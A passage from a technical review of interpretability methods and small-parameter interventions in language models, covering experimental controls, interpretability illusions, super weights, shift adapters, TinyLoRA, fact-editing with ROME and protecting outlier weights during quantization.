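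A dose-response curve helps to identify edits that cause general damage. The experimenter applies the change at several strengths and compares them with the range found in ordinary text. Suppose the stream's component along some direction usually lies between −3 and 5. Moving it from 0 to 4 keeps it within that range, but moving it to 40 puts the network in a state it has never been in. An effect that starts within the normal range, grows steadily and reverses when the sign of the edit reverses is good evidence that the network responds to that direction. An effect that appears only at 40, together with repetition or broken grammar, is more likely to be general damage.

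In Srivastav's language-steering experiments, a strength of 1 moves the residual stream by the average gap between English and Chinese. Many of the best settings for Qwen used a strength of 2 or 3, which moves an average English state well past the average Chinese one. These results show that the direction can control the output language, but they are weaker evidence that shifts of the same size along it normally determine Qwen's language.

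### What a norm-matched control rules out

A norm-matched control checks whether the size of an edit explains its effect, and it works well in Srivastav's experiments. When Qwen was answering in Chinese, steering it towards English at layer 18 cut the share of Chinese characters in its answers from 89.0% to 0.1%, but adding a random vector of the same length only cut it to 86.6%.

The random vector is not a very demanding control. Qwen's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, so a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular direction. Most of the random vector therefore lies in directions along which activations may hardly vary on ordinary text, and almost any direction taken from the model's own activations might have a larger effect. A stricter control would use the difference in activations between two unrelated groups of texts, such as sport and cookery,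 scaled to the same length.

Comparing the tested vector with one random vector is also not enough. If the tested vector were no different from random ones, it would have the larger effect half the time. It would have the largest effect in a group of 20 only one time in 20, so beating 19 random vectors corresponds to the usual 5% significance level.

Changing two single weights by the same amount is an unfair comparison if their inputs differ greatly in size, because the weight with the larger input will change the output more. A better control changes the second weight until its contribution to the block's output has shifted by as much as the first weight's did. If shifting coordinate 3968 in Llama-7B by 1,000 destroys the generated text and shifting other coordinates by 1,000 doesn't, the effect depends on which coordinate is shifted as well as on the size of the shift.

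### How the measure can hide damage

Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity about 4,400-fold but only lowered its ARC-Easy accuracy from 73.3% to 60.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 73% of its advantage over guessing. On Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would score 50%, Subramanian and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.3%, so the model kept about 70% of its advantage.

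This is possible because a forced-choice test only compares the answers with each other, so it can't detect damage that raises all their errors equally. Suppose the model's average prediction errors on four answers are 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.2, and it picks the lowest, which is correct. If the damage adds 8 to every error, the perplexity of each answer rises almost 3,000-fold, but the order stays the same and the model still picks the correct answer.

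Perplexity can also fail to reveal damage, as happened when DeepSeek-R1's super experts were removed. A claim that a model "collapses" should therefore be based on tests of prediction, forced choice and free writing.

Some measures also have a floor or a ceiling. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B both fell to the floor of about 25% on ARC-Easy after losing their super weights, so the test can't show which model was damaged more. Probabilities have a ceiling at 1, and adding a constant to a token's score hardly changes a probability already close to it. The log odds still rise by the full constant, so they are a better measure of the edit's strength.

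### Rounding errors

Language models usually run with rounded numbers. In the common 16-bit format float16, neighbouring values near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so if a coordinate of the stream holds 1,000, adding 0.2 still gives 1,000. An experimenter who tests a massive activation with small steps could wrongly conclude that the model is insensitive to it, because rounding removed the change.

Rounding can also make an effect look infinite. Subramanian and colleagues measured most of their perplexities in float16, and the values for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were infinite. One possible cause is that float16 can't represent positive numbers much below 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the probability of a single correct token rounds to zero, its prediction error is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the whole dataset. The accuracy scores confirm that both models failed, but the infinite perplexities don't show that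 they failed worse than OLMo-7B.

Subramanian and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights because their memory was limited. Perplexity was 8.92 both before and after they zeroed two large weights. The 8-bit rounding could in principle have hidden a small effect, but accuracy measured in float16 also barely changed. Repeating a surprising result in 32-bit arithmetic is a simple way to rule out rounding as the cause.

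### When a part does more than the whole

Some experiments move the output exactly as intended but credit the wrong part of the network. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction of an activation vector. Let h be the vector on the current input, h′ the vector on another input, and v a direction of length 1. The patch replaces h with

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

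Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to train a direction until patching it produces the desired answer.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden values are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is strongly connected to the output but is always zero.

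Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5:

| Part patched | New hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which stays off on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Copying the first two units in full exposes the illusion, because their combined effect is zero.

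They argue that such directions are common in feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units in each block but only 768 coordinates in its residual stream, so W_out must discard at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations. Those dimensions can vary with the input without affecting the output, as the first unit does in the example. DAS found a direction in one of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward blocks that seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that this block contributed very little to the task.

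The same algebra applies to weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to adding a rank-one matrix to W_out, which is how some methods edit a model's factual knowledge. Such an edit can succeed by opening a dormant path, even if the model doesn't store the fact in that matrix. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that the edits work about as well where the fact doesn't seem to be stored as where it does. Changing an answer by editing a matrix is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from that matrix.

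### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" because they think these directions reflect how networks really represent information. They also criticise the test Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions. The test removes the part of v that W_out discards and patches along the rest, and a much smaller effect is taken as a sign of an illusion.

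Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third unit in the example, which carries the signal. Patching along the remaining part of (0, 0, 1) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the full effect.

However, this result depends on how one scales the remaining part. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and expect this to make the correct direction look even worse. In this example, rescaling makes the correct direction look better. With only one output, the remaining part is the same for both directions, (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling, and patching along it gives 5, so both directions pass. The test therefore can't distinguish the two paths in this example, whichever scaling we use.

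Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the directions in the feed-forward blocks produced the intended name on at most 4.2% of prompts, although the model solves the original task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the difference between the two names' scores, which can shrink a lot before the model changes its answer, so the disagreement is partly about which measure to use.

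The direction is real in the sense that patching it changes the output. The claim that the network uses it on ordinary inputs is an illusion, because the table shows that the first two units together contribute nothing.

### How common is the excess?

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made comparing a part's effect with the whole's a general control. They proved that these effects are additive for small changes. If we divide an activation vector into perpendicular pieces, patch each piece separately and sum the resulting changes in the output, the total equals the change from copying the entire vector. In the toy example, patching the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by +4 and −4, so patching the first two units together leaves it unchanged. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite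 direction.

They first tested the state just before the output, where copying the whole vector has the same total effect, T, as changing the entire input. They trained single directions with DAS in 14 language models and counted only the 1,124 cases in which some direction could exceed T. With the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a stronger prediction of the target answer, DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of these cases. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they instead trained the directions to match T, starting from the same initial values, the median result was within 3.0% of T. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective rather than the network.

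In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, copying the state at the verb of a film review in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the direction DAS learned moved it by 0.86 T. Most of that gap disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, so the direction worked mainly by making the last token attend more to the verb. The median gap was smaller, at 0.14 T.

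Testing on new prompts doesn't expose this artefact. New prompts correct for luck in choosing a direction, but the excess is a stable property of the direction that the objective selects. At the last state, DAS still exceeded T on unseen prompts in 223 of 224 cases from one dataset.

These experiments all change one vector at one layer and token position. They are relevant to bias vectors because researchers train bias vectors with similar objectives. A trained bias vector can have a large, repeatable effect on a behaviour without acting through any path the model normally uses to produce that behaviour.

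### Effective weights and helpful weights

A weight can also influence the output without being useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measures influence and usefulness separately. A weight's effectiveness is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, estimated as a KL divergence. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the average loss, which is negative when the model predicts better without the weight.

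A weight's effectiveness doesn't show whether the weight improves the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and a weight then adds 0.2 to the score for "yes". The weight's effectiveness is about 0.005 whatever the right answer is. But the weight lowers the average loss by 0.035 if "yes" is correct 70% of the time, and raises it by 0.045 if "yes" is correct 30% of the time.

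Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices together to get about 331 million "virtual weights" and ablated those rather than the parameters themselves. Each virtual weight links an input (such as a token) or an internal feature to another feature or a possible output. Removing one doesn't correspond to editing any single original parameter.

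The token "IN" shows why a weight's size is misleading. Its largest direct virtual weight increases the predicted probability of "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight only ever makes predictions worse, but it has little effect because other paths outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to interference, which arises when a model passes many connections through a narrow residual stream.

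Ranking virtual weights by effectiveness worked better than ranking them by size. In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful, while helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. A very large effect on the output is therefore good evidence that a weight helps this model, but when the effect is moderate, it is hard to tell whether the weight helps or harms.

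Measuring whether a weight helps takes far more data, because it usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used about a billion tokens for the sample. Two paths can also cancel out. The largest positive weights into one feature came from the token's position, but the attention path supplied nearly equal and opposite amounts, so together they acted as a roughly constant bias. Anyone who looked at only one path would have concluded that the feature depends on position.

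### Artefacts and their controls

| Artefact | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky winner of a large search | The effect shrinks on new inputs | Measure again on inputs that played no part in the choice |
| Sorted list of ordinary effects | The top group beats a random group, but no member stands out | Compare with the best values expected from sorting, and test the same candidates on new tasks |
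| Effect of the architecture alone | An untrained network gives a similar result | Run the full analysis on a random twin, or randomise one block |
| Unnatural state | Zero, mean and resample ablation disagree | Restore the usual value, or copy related activations together |
| Oversized edit | The effect starts far outside the normal range, along with repetition | Vary the dose and compare with many vectors of the same length |
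| Hidden damage | Forced-choice accuracy survives but perplexity or free writing fails | Use several measures, including generated text |
| Floor, ceiling or rounding | Different edits give identical scores, no change at all or infinite values | Use log odds and repeat the test in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Compensation by other parts | Removing one part does little, but removing two does great harm | Ablate candidates in pairs |
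| Dependence on units or coordinates | The ranking changes after rescaling or rotation | Compare steps by their effect, and test whole directions |
| Dormant path | A direction has a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it | Patch the whole vector at the same place |
| Influence without benefit | The output changes but the loss stays the same or falls after removal | Measure the change in loss and its sign |

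## Is a high-leverage parameter a good place to intervene?

Whether to intervene on a high-leverage parameter depends on the goal. Engineers need to protect super weights when they compress a model, but training super weights ruined both models researchers tried it on. The small changes that have worked best add a constant vector at every layer or adjust every weight matrix slightly, and neither requires finding a high-leverage parameter first.

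### Training super weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the weights a model can't do without are also good weights to train. They labelled between 100 and 8,192 weights as super weights and trained only those, using 2,251 ARC-Easy questions. As a control, they trained 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights, excluding the super weights. They also used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a weight matrix, so that training relatively few numbers changes every entry.

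| What they trained | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Super weights and adjacent entries | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.18% | – |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | – |

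Training the super weights reduced the models' accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, which is about 25%. Training 1,000 or 8,192 of them gave similar results. On Winogrande, training 1,000 super weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy from 61.6% to 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The random control ran only once, in one model. Its 38-point lead over the super weights is far too large to be luck, but its 3.5-point gain over the original model is less certain, because LoRA scores varied by more than that between experiments. LoRA on OLMo-1B's attention matrices scored 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in another, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 points. For OLMo-7B, the two figures were 77.3% and 66.05%, and the lower one is worse than the original model. Gaps this large probably reflect some difference between the experiments besides the seed.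 The control therefore shows that training scattered weights doesn't have to destroy a model, but it is weak evidence that doing so improves one.

### Was the step too large?

Every run used the same learning rate, 0.0001, which may suit ordinary weights but be far too high for super weights. The training algorithm was a version of Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Moving a weight by δ changes the output by δ times the weight's input. If that input is 100 times larger than usual, the same step changes the output 100 times as much. Close to a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the change, so overshooting raises the loss 10,000 times as much.

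The sizes of the changes fit this explanation. Three passes through the questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, enough to move a weight by about 0.04. The large weights in OLMo-1B had an average magnitude of 0.206, and training changed them by 8.2% on average and 30.9% at most. In one run that included adjacent entries, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, a sign that the steps were too large.

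Subramanian and colleagues argue that curvature is unusually high at super weights, but their measurements give this little support. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, most layers had inputs 5 to 10 times larger than average at the candidate positions, so their theory predicts 25 to 100 times the usual curvature. The mean ratio of curvature at candidate positions to curvature at random positions was only 2.48, and the median was 0.86, so the typical candidate had slightly less curvature than a random weight. But nobody had confirmed that this model has super weights, so they may have measured the wrong positions.

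Tripling Llama-7B's super weight barely affected its accuracy, which is evidence against the step-size explanation. An 8% change to one genuine super weight may therefore be harmless. The damage could instead come from many large weights changing together, since weights in the same row all feed the same output coordinate. Repeating the training at several lower learning rates would show whether the step size caused the collapse.

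### Which weights did the experiment train?

It is also unclear how many of the trained weights were super weights. The methods section describes ranking all the attention and feed-forward weights by magnitude, while the limitations section attributes the trained weights' coordinates to Yu and colleagues' search for activation spikes. That search can't have supplied them all, because Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. At least 98 of the 100 weights trained in OLMo-1B must have been chosen another way, presumably just for their magnitude.

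If the ranking covered every matrix, the random control was also poorly matched. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 52% of the 100 largest weights were in down-projections, whereas all the random weights came from there. Some of the damage could therefore have come from changing large attention weights. A fairer control would train equally large weights from the same matrices, after checking that removing them does no harm.

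The experiment with adjacent entries trained a 3 × 3 patch around each selected weight to give the weight some local context. But reordering a layer's hidden units leaves its function unchanged and gives most weights new neighbours, so adjacency in the matrix is little evidence that weights work together. Training the whole row or column would be a better test.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to coordinated changes across a whole layer. This might explain why LoRA did better than the random weights, but it can't explain the collapse, because changes to the random weights weren't coordinated either and didn't cause a collapse.

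The results show that training large weights with this recipe destroys two OLMo models, but not that super weights are untrainable. Researchers could test this by training only OLMo-1B's two confirmed super weights, at several learning rates and with several seeds.

### Training one vector at every layer

Constant vectors have been much easier to train. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used the same design as Sinii and colleagues, which they call a "shift adapter". They trained one vector at the end of every layer and froze all the original weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and a stream of 1,536 coordinates, so its shift adapter has 43,008 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8.

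These are the mean accuracies over 17 tasks and 18 models:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original models | 0.620 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 |
| Training all the weights | 0.718 |

The shift adapter and LoRA were within 0.012 of each other on every task. The result for training all the weights is less informative because those runs lasted only 500 steps and might have improved with more. Gröger and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, model and task. The best rates for the shift adapter ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, so a method that fails at one learning rate may work well at another.

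In most of the tasks, the model picks an answer or a label, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. On DBpedia, where the model sorts articles by topic, mean accuracy rose from 0.511 to 0.985. In a separate test on four other tasks, four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 0.07 on average, while LoRA raised it by 0.17. Seeing the format therefore seems to account for only part of the improvement.

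A constant vector is much worse at storing new information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary pairs. The models answered about 205 entries correctly from a table of 250, but only 115 from a table of 500. LoRA at rank 1 got 95% of the 500 right. In another test, a correct answer depended on an arbitrary word assigned to each letter of the alphabet. After training on eight letters, shift adapters answered 28% of questions correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the others.

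How well the shift adapter works also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, trained on 9 billion tokens, could write in about 40 non-Latin scripts with LoRA but only 7 or 8 with a shift adapter. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. This suggests that adding a constant vector mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

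### Sufficient but not strictly necessary

LoRA can change its output differently for each input, but much of its benefit comes from a constant. If LoRA adds ΔW to a matrix, z is the matrix's input and μ is the average input, then LoRA adds

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW(z − μ)

to the matrix's output. The term ΔW μ is the same on every input, and Gröger and colleagues call it the shared component. Keeping only this component at every adapted matrix preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks. Removing it and keeping the rest preserved 61%.

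These percentages add up to 146%, so each part can partly replace the other. The constant is often sufficient but not strictly necessary. Two other ways of removing it give even weaker evidence that it is necessary. LoRA kept 84% of its gain when the experimenters estimated separate constants for the last token of the prompt and for the earlier tokens, and removed each from the corresponding tokens. It kept 75% when they removed everything LoRA added along the constant's direction.

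The models depended more on the constant for some other behaviours. The experimenters trained LoRA on nine of them, including answering in French and repeating the last word of the prompt. The shared component alone preserved 86% of the gain. Removing it left 33% of the gain for traits such as speaking like a pirate, 57% for simple rules such as copying the prompt, and 26% for arbitrary mappings.

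The constant doesn't always have to stay active. In tests on six tasks and behaviours, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when it was active only while the model wrote the answer. An experimenter could therefore limit an intervention to the prompt, whereas a permanent change to a bias vector would also be active during the answer.

### How precise must the shift be?

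Gröger and colleagues scaled and rotated the trained vectors to see how far they could move them before the effect faded. They did this for the nine behaviours, not for the 17 tasks.

| Change to the trained vectors | At least 90% of the gain remains | At least half of the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.80 to 1.34 times the trained size | 0.61 to 1.86 times the trained size |
| Rotation | up to 34° | up to 50° |
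| Rotation towards another trait's vector | up to 13° | up to 26° |

The vector's size needs to be fairly accurate, but its direction can be less accurate. A 34° rotation leaves 83% of the vector's length along the trained direction and adds a perpendicular component equal to 56% of its length. That component does little harm in an arbitrary direction, but if it points towards another trait, a component of only 22% (a 13° rotation) is enough to reduce the gain by a tenth. This is another reason to be cautious about using random vectors as controls.

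Finding a vector within these limits is harder than adding it. Gröger and colleagues compared their shift adapters with steering vectors calculated from the model's activations in three standard ways. The shift adapters averaged 0.68 and the best calculated vectors averaged 0.17, where a higher score means the output better matches the target behaviour.

### From BitFit to 13 numbers

Training biases alone is an older idea. BitFit, which Ben Zaken, Goldberg and Ravfogel introduced in 2022, trains a model's existing biases together with a new output layer for each task. According to Gröger and colleagues, it was competitive on classification tasks with training all the weights. But its accuracy doesn't show how much the biases contribute alone, because BitFit also trains the output layer.

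BitFit has little to train in recent models. Of the 18 models in the shift adapter study, 13 have no biases, and the other five have them only in the query, key and value projections of attention. Changing a value bias adds the same vector to the attention block's output at every token, because the attention weights sum to one. That vector then passes through the feed-forward block in the same layer, where its effect depends on the input. A shift adapter adds its vector after the feed-forward block, so its effect doesn't depend on the input until the next layer.

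Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer numbers, but each one affects many weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by finding the two strongest directions in each weight matrix W, using a standard factorisation called singular value decomposition. It stores these directions in fixed matrices U, Σ and V, and then changes W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

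where each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. The method trains only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many weight matrices can share them. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 trained numbers jointly adjust seven matrices in each of the 28 layers. They therefore change several billion weights.

Rewarding correct answers to GSM8K problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Training on written solutions raised it only to 83% and 84%, respectively. With the same rewards for correct answers, training a single number shared by all the matrices raised accuracy by about four points.

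Part of the 15-point gain may come from answering in the expected format. In a second experiment with a different set-up, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Average accuracy over six sets of maths problems, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and mainly learns a different style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and all the experiments were in maths.

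The number of trained parameters is not very informative unless we also know what they change. Suppose W is a model's original weights and W* is its weights after full training. The model W + t(W* − W) has only one adjustable parameter, t, yet setting t to 1 reproduces the fully trained model. TinyLoRA's result is more impressive because it fixes the directions in which the weights can change before training starts. But its 13 trained parameters are not 13 influential weights found in the original model.

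Changing a whole matrix can also amount to adding one vector. Gröger and colleagues describe work by Atticus Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that isn't in the prompt. LoRA applied to one layer of Gemma-3-12B added vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction at every token. A single constant vector could also produce the learned behaviour. This is one vector at one layer, so it is closer to a single bias vector than the shift adapter is.

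| Method | What it trains | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weight training | 100 to 8,192 weights | Only those weights |
| BitFit | Existing biases and a new output layer | Bias vectors wherever the model has them |
| Shift adapter | 43,008 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B | One constant vector at every layer |
| TinyLoRA | 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B | 196 weight matrices |
| LoRA on one layer | Two thin matrices for each matrix it adapts | Roughly one constant vector at that layer |

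### Does locating a function show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. The experimenters then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

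tracing effect = probability with noise and restored activations − probability with noise

They edited the same facts with ROME, which replaces an answer with a chosen false one by adding a rank-one matrix to one down-projection. The edit changes a whole matrix rather than just one weight. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

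The size of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1%.

A ceiling effect may have contributed to this result. On average, edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Most of the 94.7% may reflect poor results at the last layer. Even so, the case for tracing remains weak, because the experimenter doesn't need to know where the model stores a fact if an edit works at almost any layer.

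Tracing and editing also have different goals. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back the right answer, while ROME needs a place where new information can override it. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing predicted success best when the edit, like tracing, aimed to recover the right answer from a noisy subject. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

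Locating a function helps in some cases, such as CARE's repairs of image classifiers. But CARE ranked units by their effect on the same defect it then repaired, and its classifiers were far smaller than GPT-J.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses the converse question of whether a successful edit at one location is evidence that the edited behavior is localized there. The GPT-J results also suggest caution about that inference, since ROME could overwrite facts at eight of the nine layers tested.

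### Side effects

Super weights are unlikely to be control points, because nearly all of the model's output depends on them.

Shift adapters do better. Gröger and colleagues tested each trained adapter on all 17 tasks. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points on the task the adapter was trained for and fell by an average of 0.4 points on the other 16. The 95% interval for the change on the other tasks is −1.1 to +0.2 points, so a large average loss is unlikely. A random vector of equal length caused the same 0.4-point drop.

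However, this average could hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. The tasks also have short answers, so perplexity and free writing would need separate checks. Side effects can differ greatly between models. In a related experiment, Gröger and colleagues trained unrestricted changes to whole weight matrices, and Mistral-7B's perplexity on WikiText roughly tripled, while that of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed about the same.

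The best tests include behaviour close to the target, because an edit can leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged and still alter answers to closely related ones. After changing the model's answer about the location of Paris, for example, Hase and colleagues would check that its answer about Marseille stayed the same.

### Protecting super weights during compression

Super weights matter most in practice when engineers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose an engineer rounds each weight in a block to one of 15 evenly spaced values, and the block has a typical magnitude of 1 but contains one weight of 58. The ratio is realistic because the large weights that Subramanian and colleagues examined in OLMo-1B averaged 58 times the size of their neighbours.

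- If the range extends to 58, the values are about 8.3 apart, and every weight smaller than about 4.1 rounds to zero.
- If the range stops at 4, the values are about 0.57 apart and the ordinary weights survive, but the large weight shrinks by 93%.

Storing the super weight separately avoids both problems. OLMo-1B has 1.28 billion parameters, and its two known super weights take up only four bytes at 16 bits each, plus a few more to record their positions. Yu and colleagues found that preserving the super weight and clipping the other outliers lets simple rounding work on much larger blocks. AWQ, SqueezeLLM and QuaRot also reduce the problem, without identifying super weights individually. Protecting super weights also matters outside compression, because a memory fault that corrupts one could disable the whole model.

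Ordinary fine-tuning may not need this protection. LoRA on OLMo-1B's down-projections can change the super weights, and it reached 68.77% on ARC-Easy, though with only one seed. Subramanian and colleagues also tested a form of protection, but they froze entries in the *attention* updates whose row and column numbers matched those of the super weights. The super weights are in other matrices, which this version of LoRA never changes. In OLMo-7B, the predictions with and without the freeze were identical for all ten seeds. That is surprising for a restriction on about 39,500 trained numbers and may mean the freeze never took effect.
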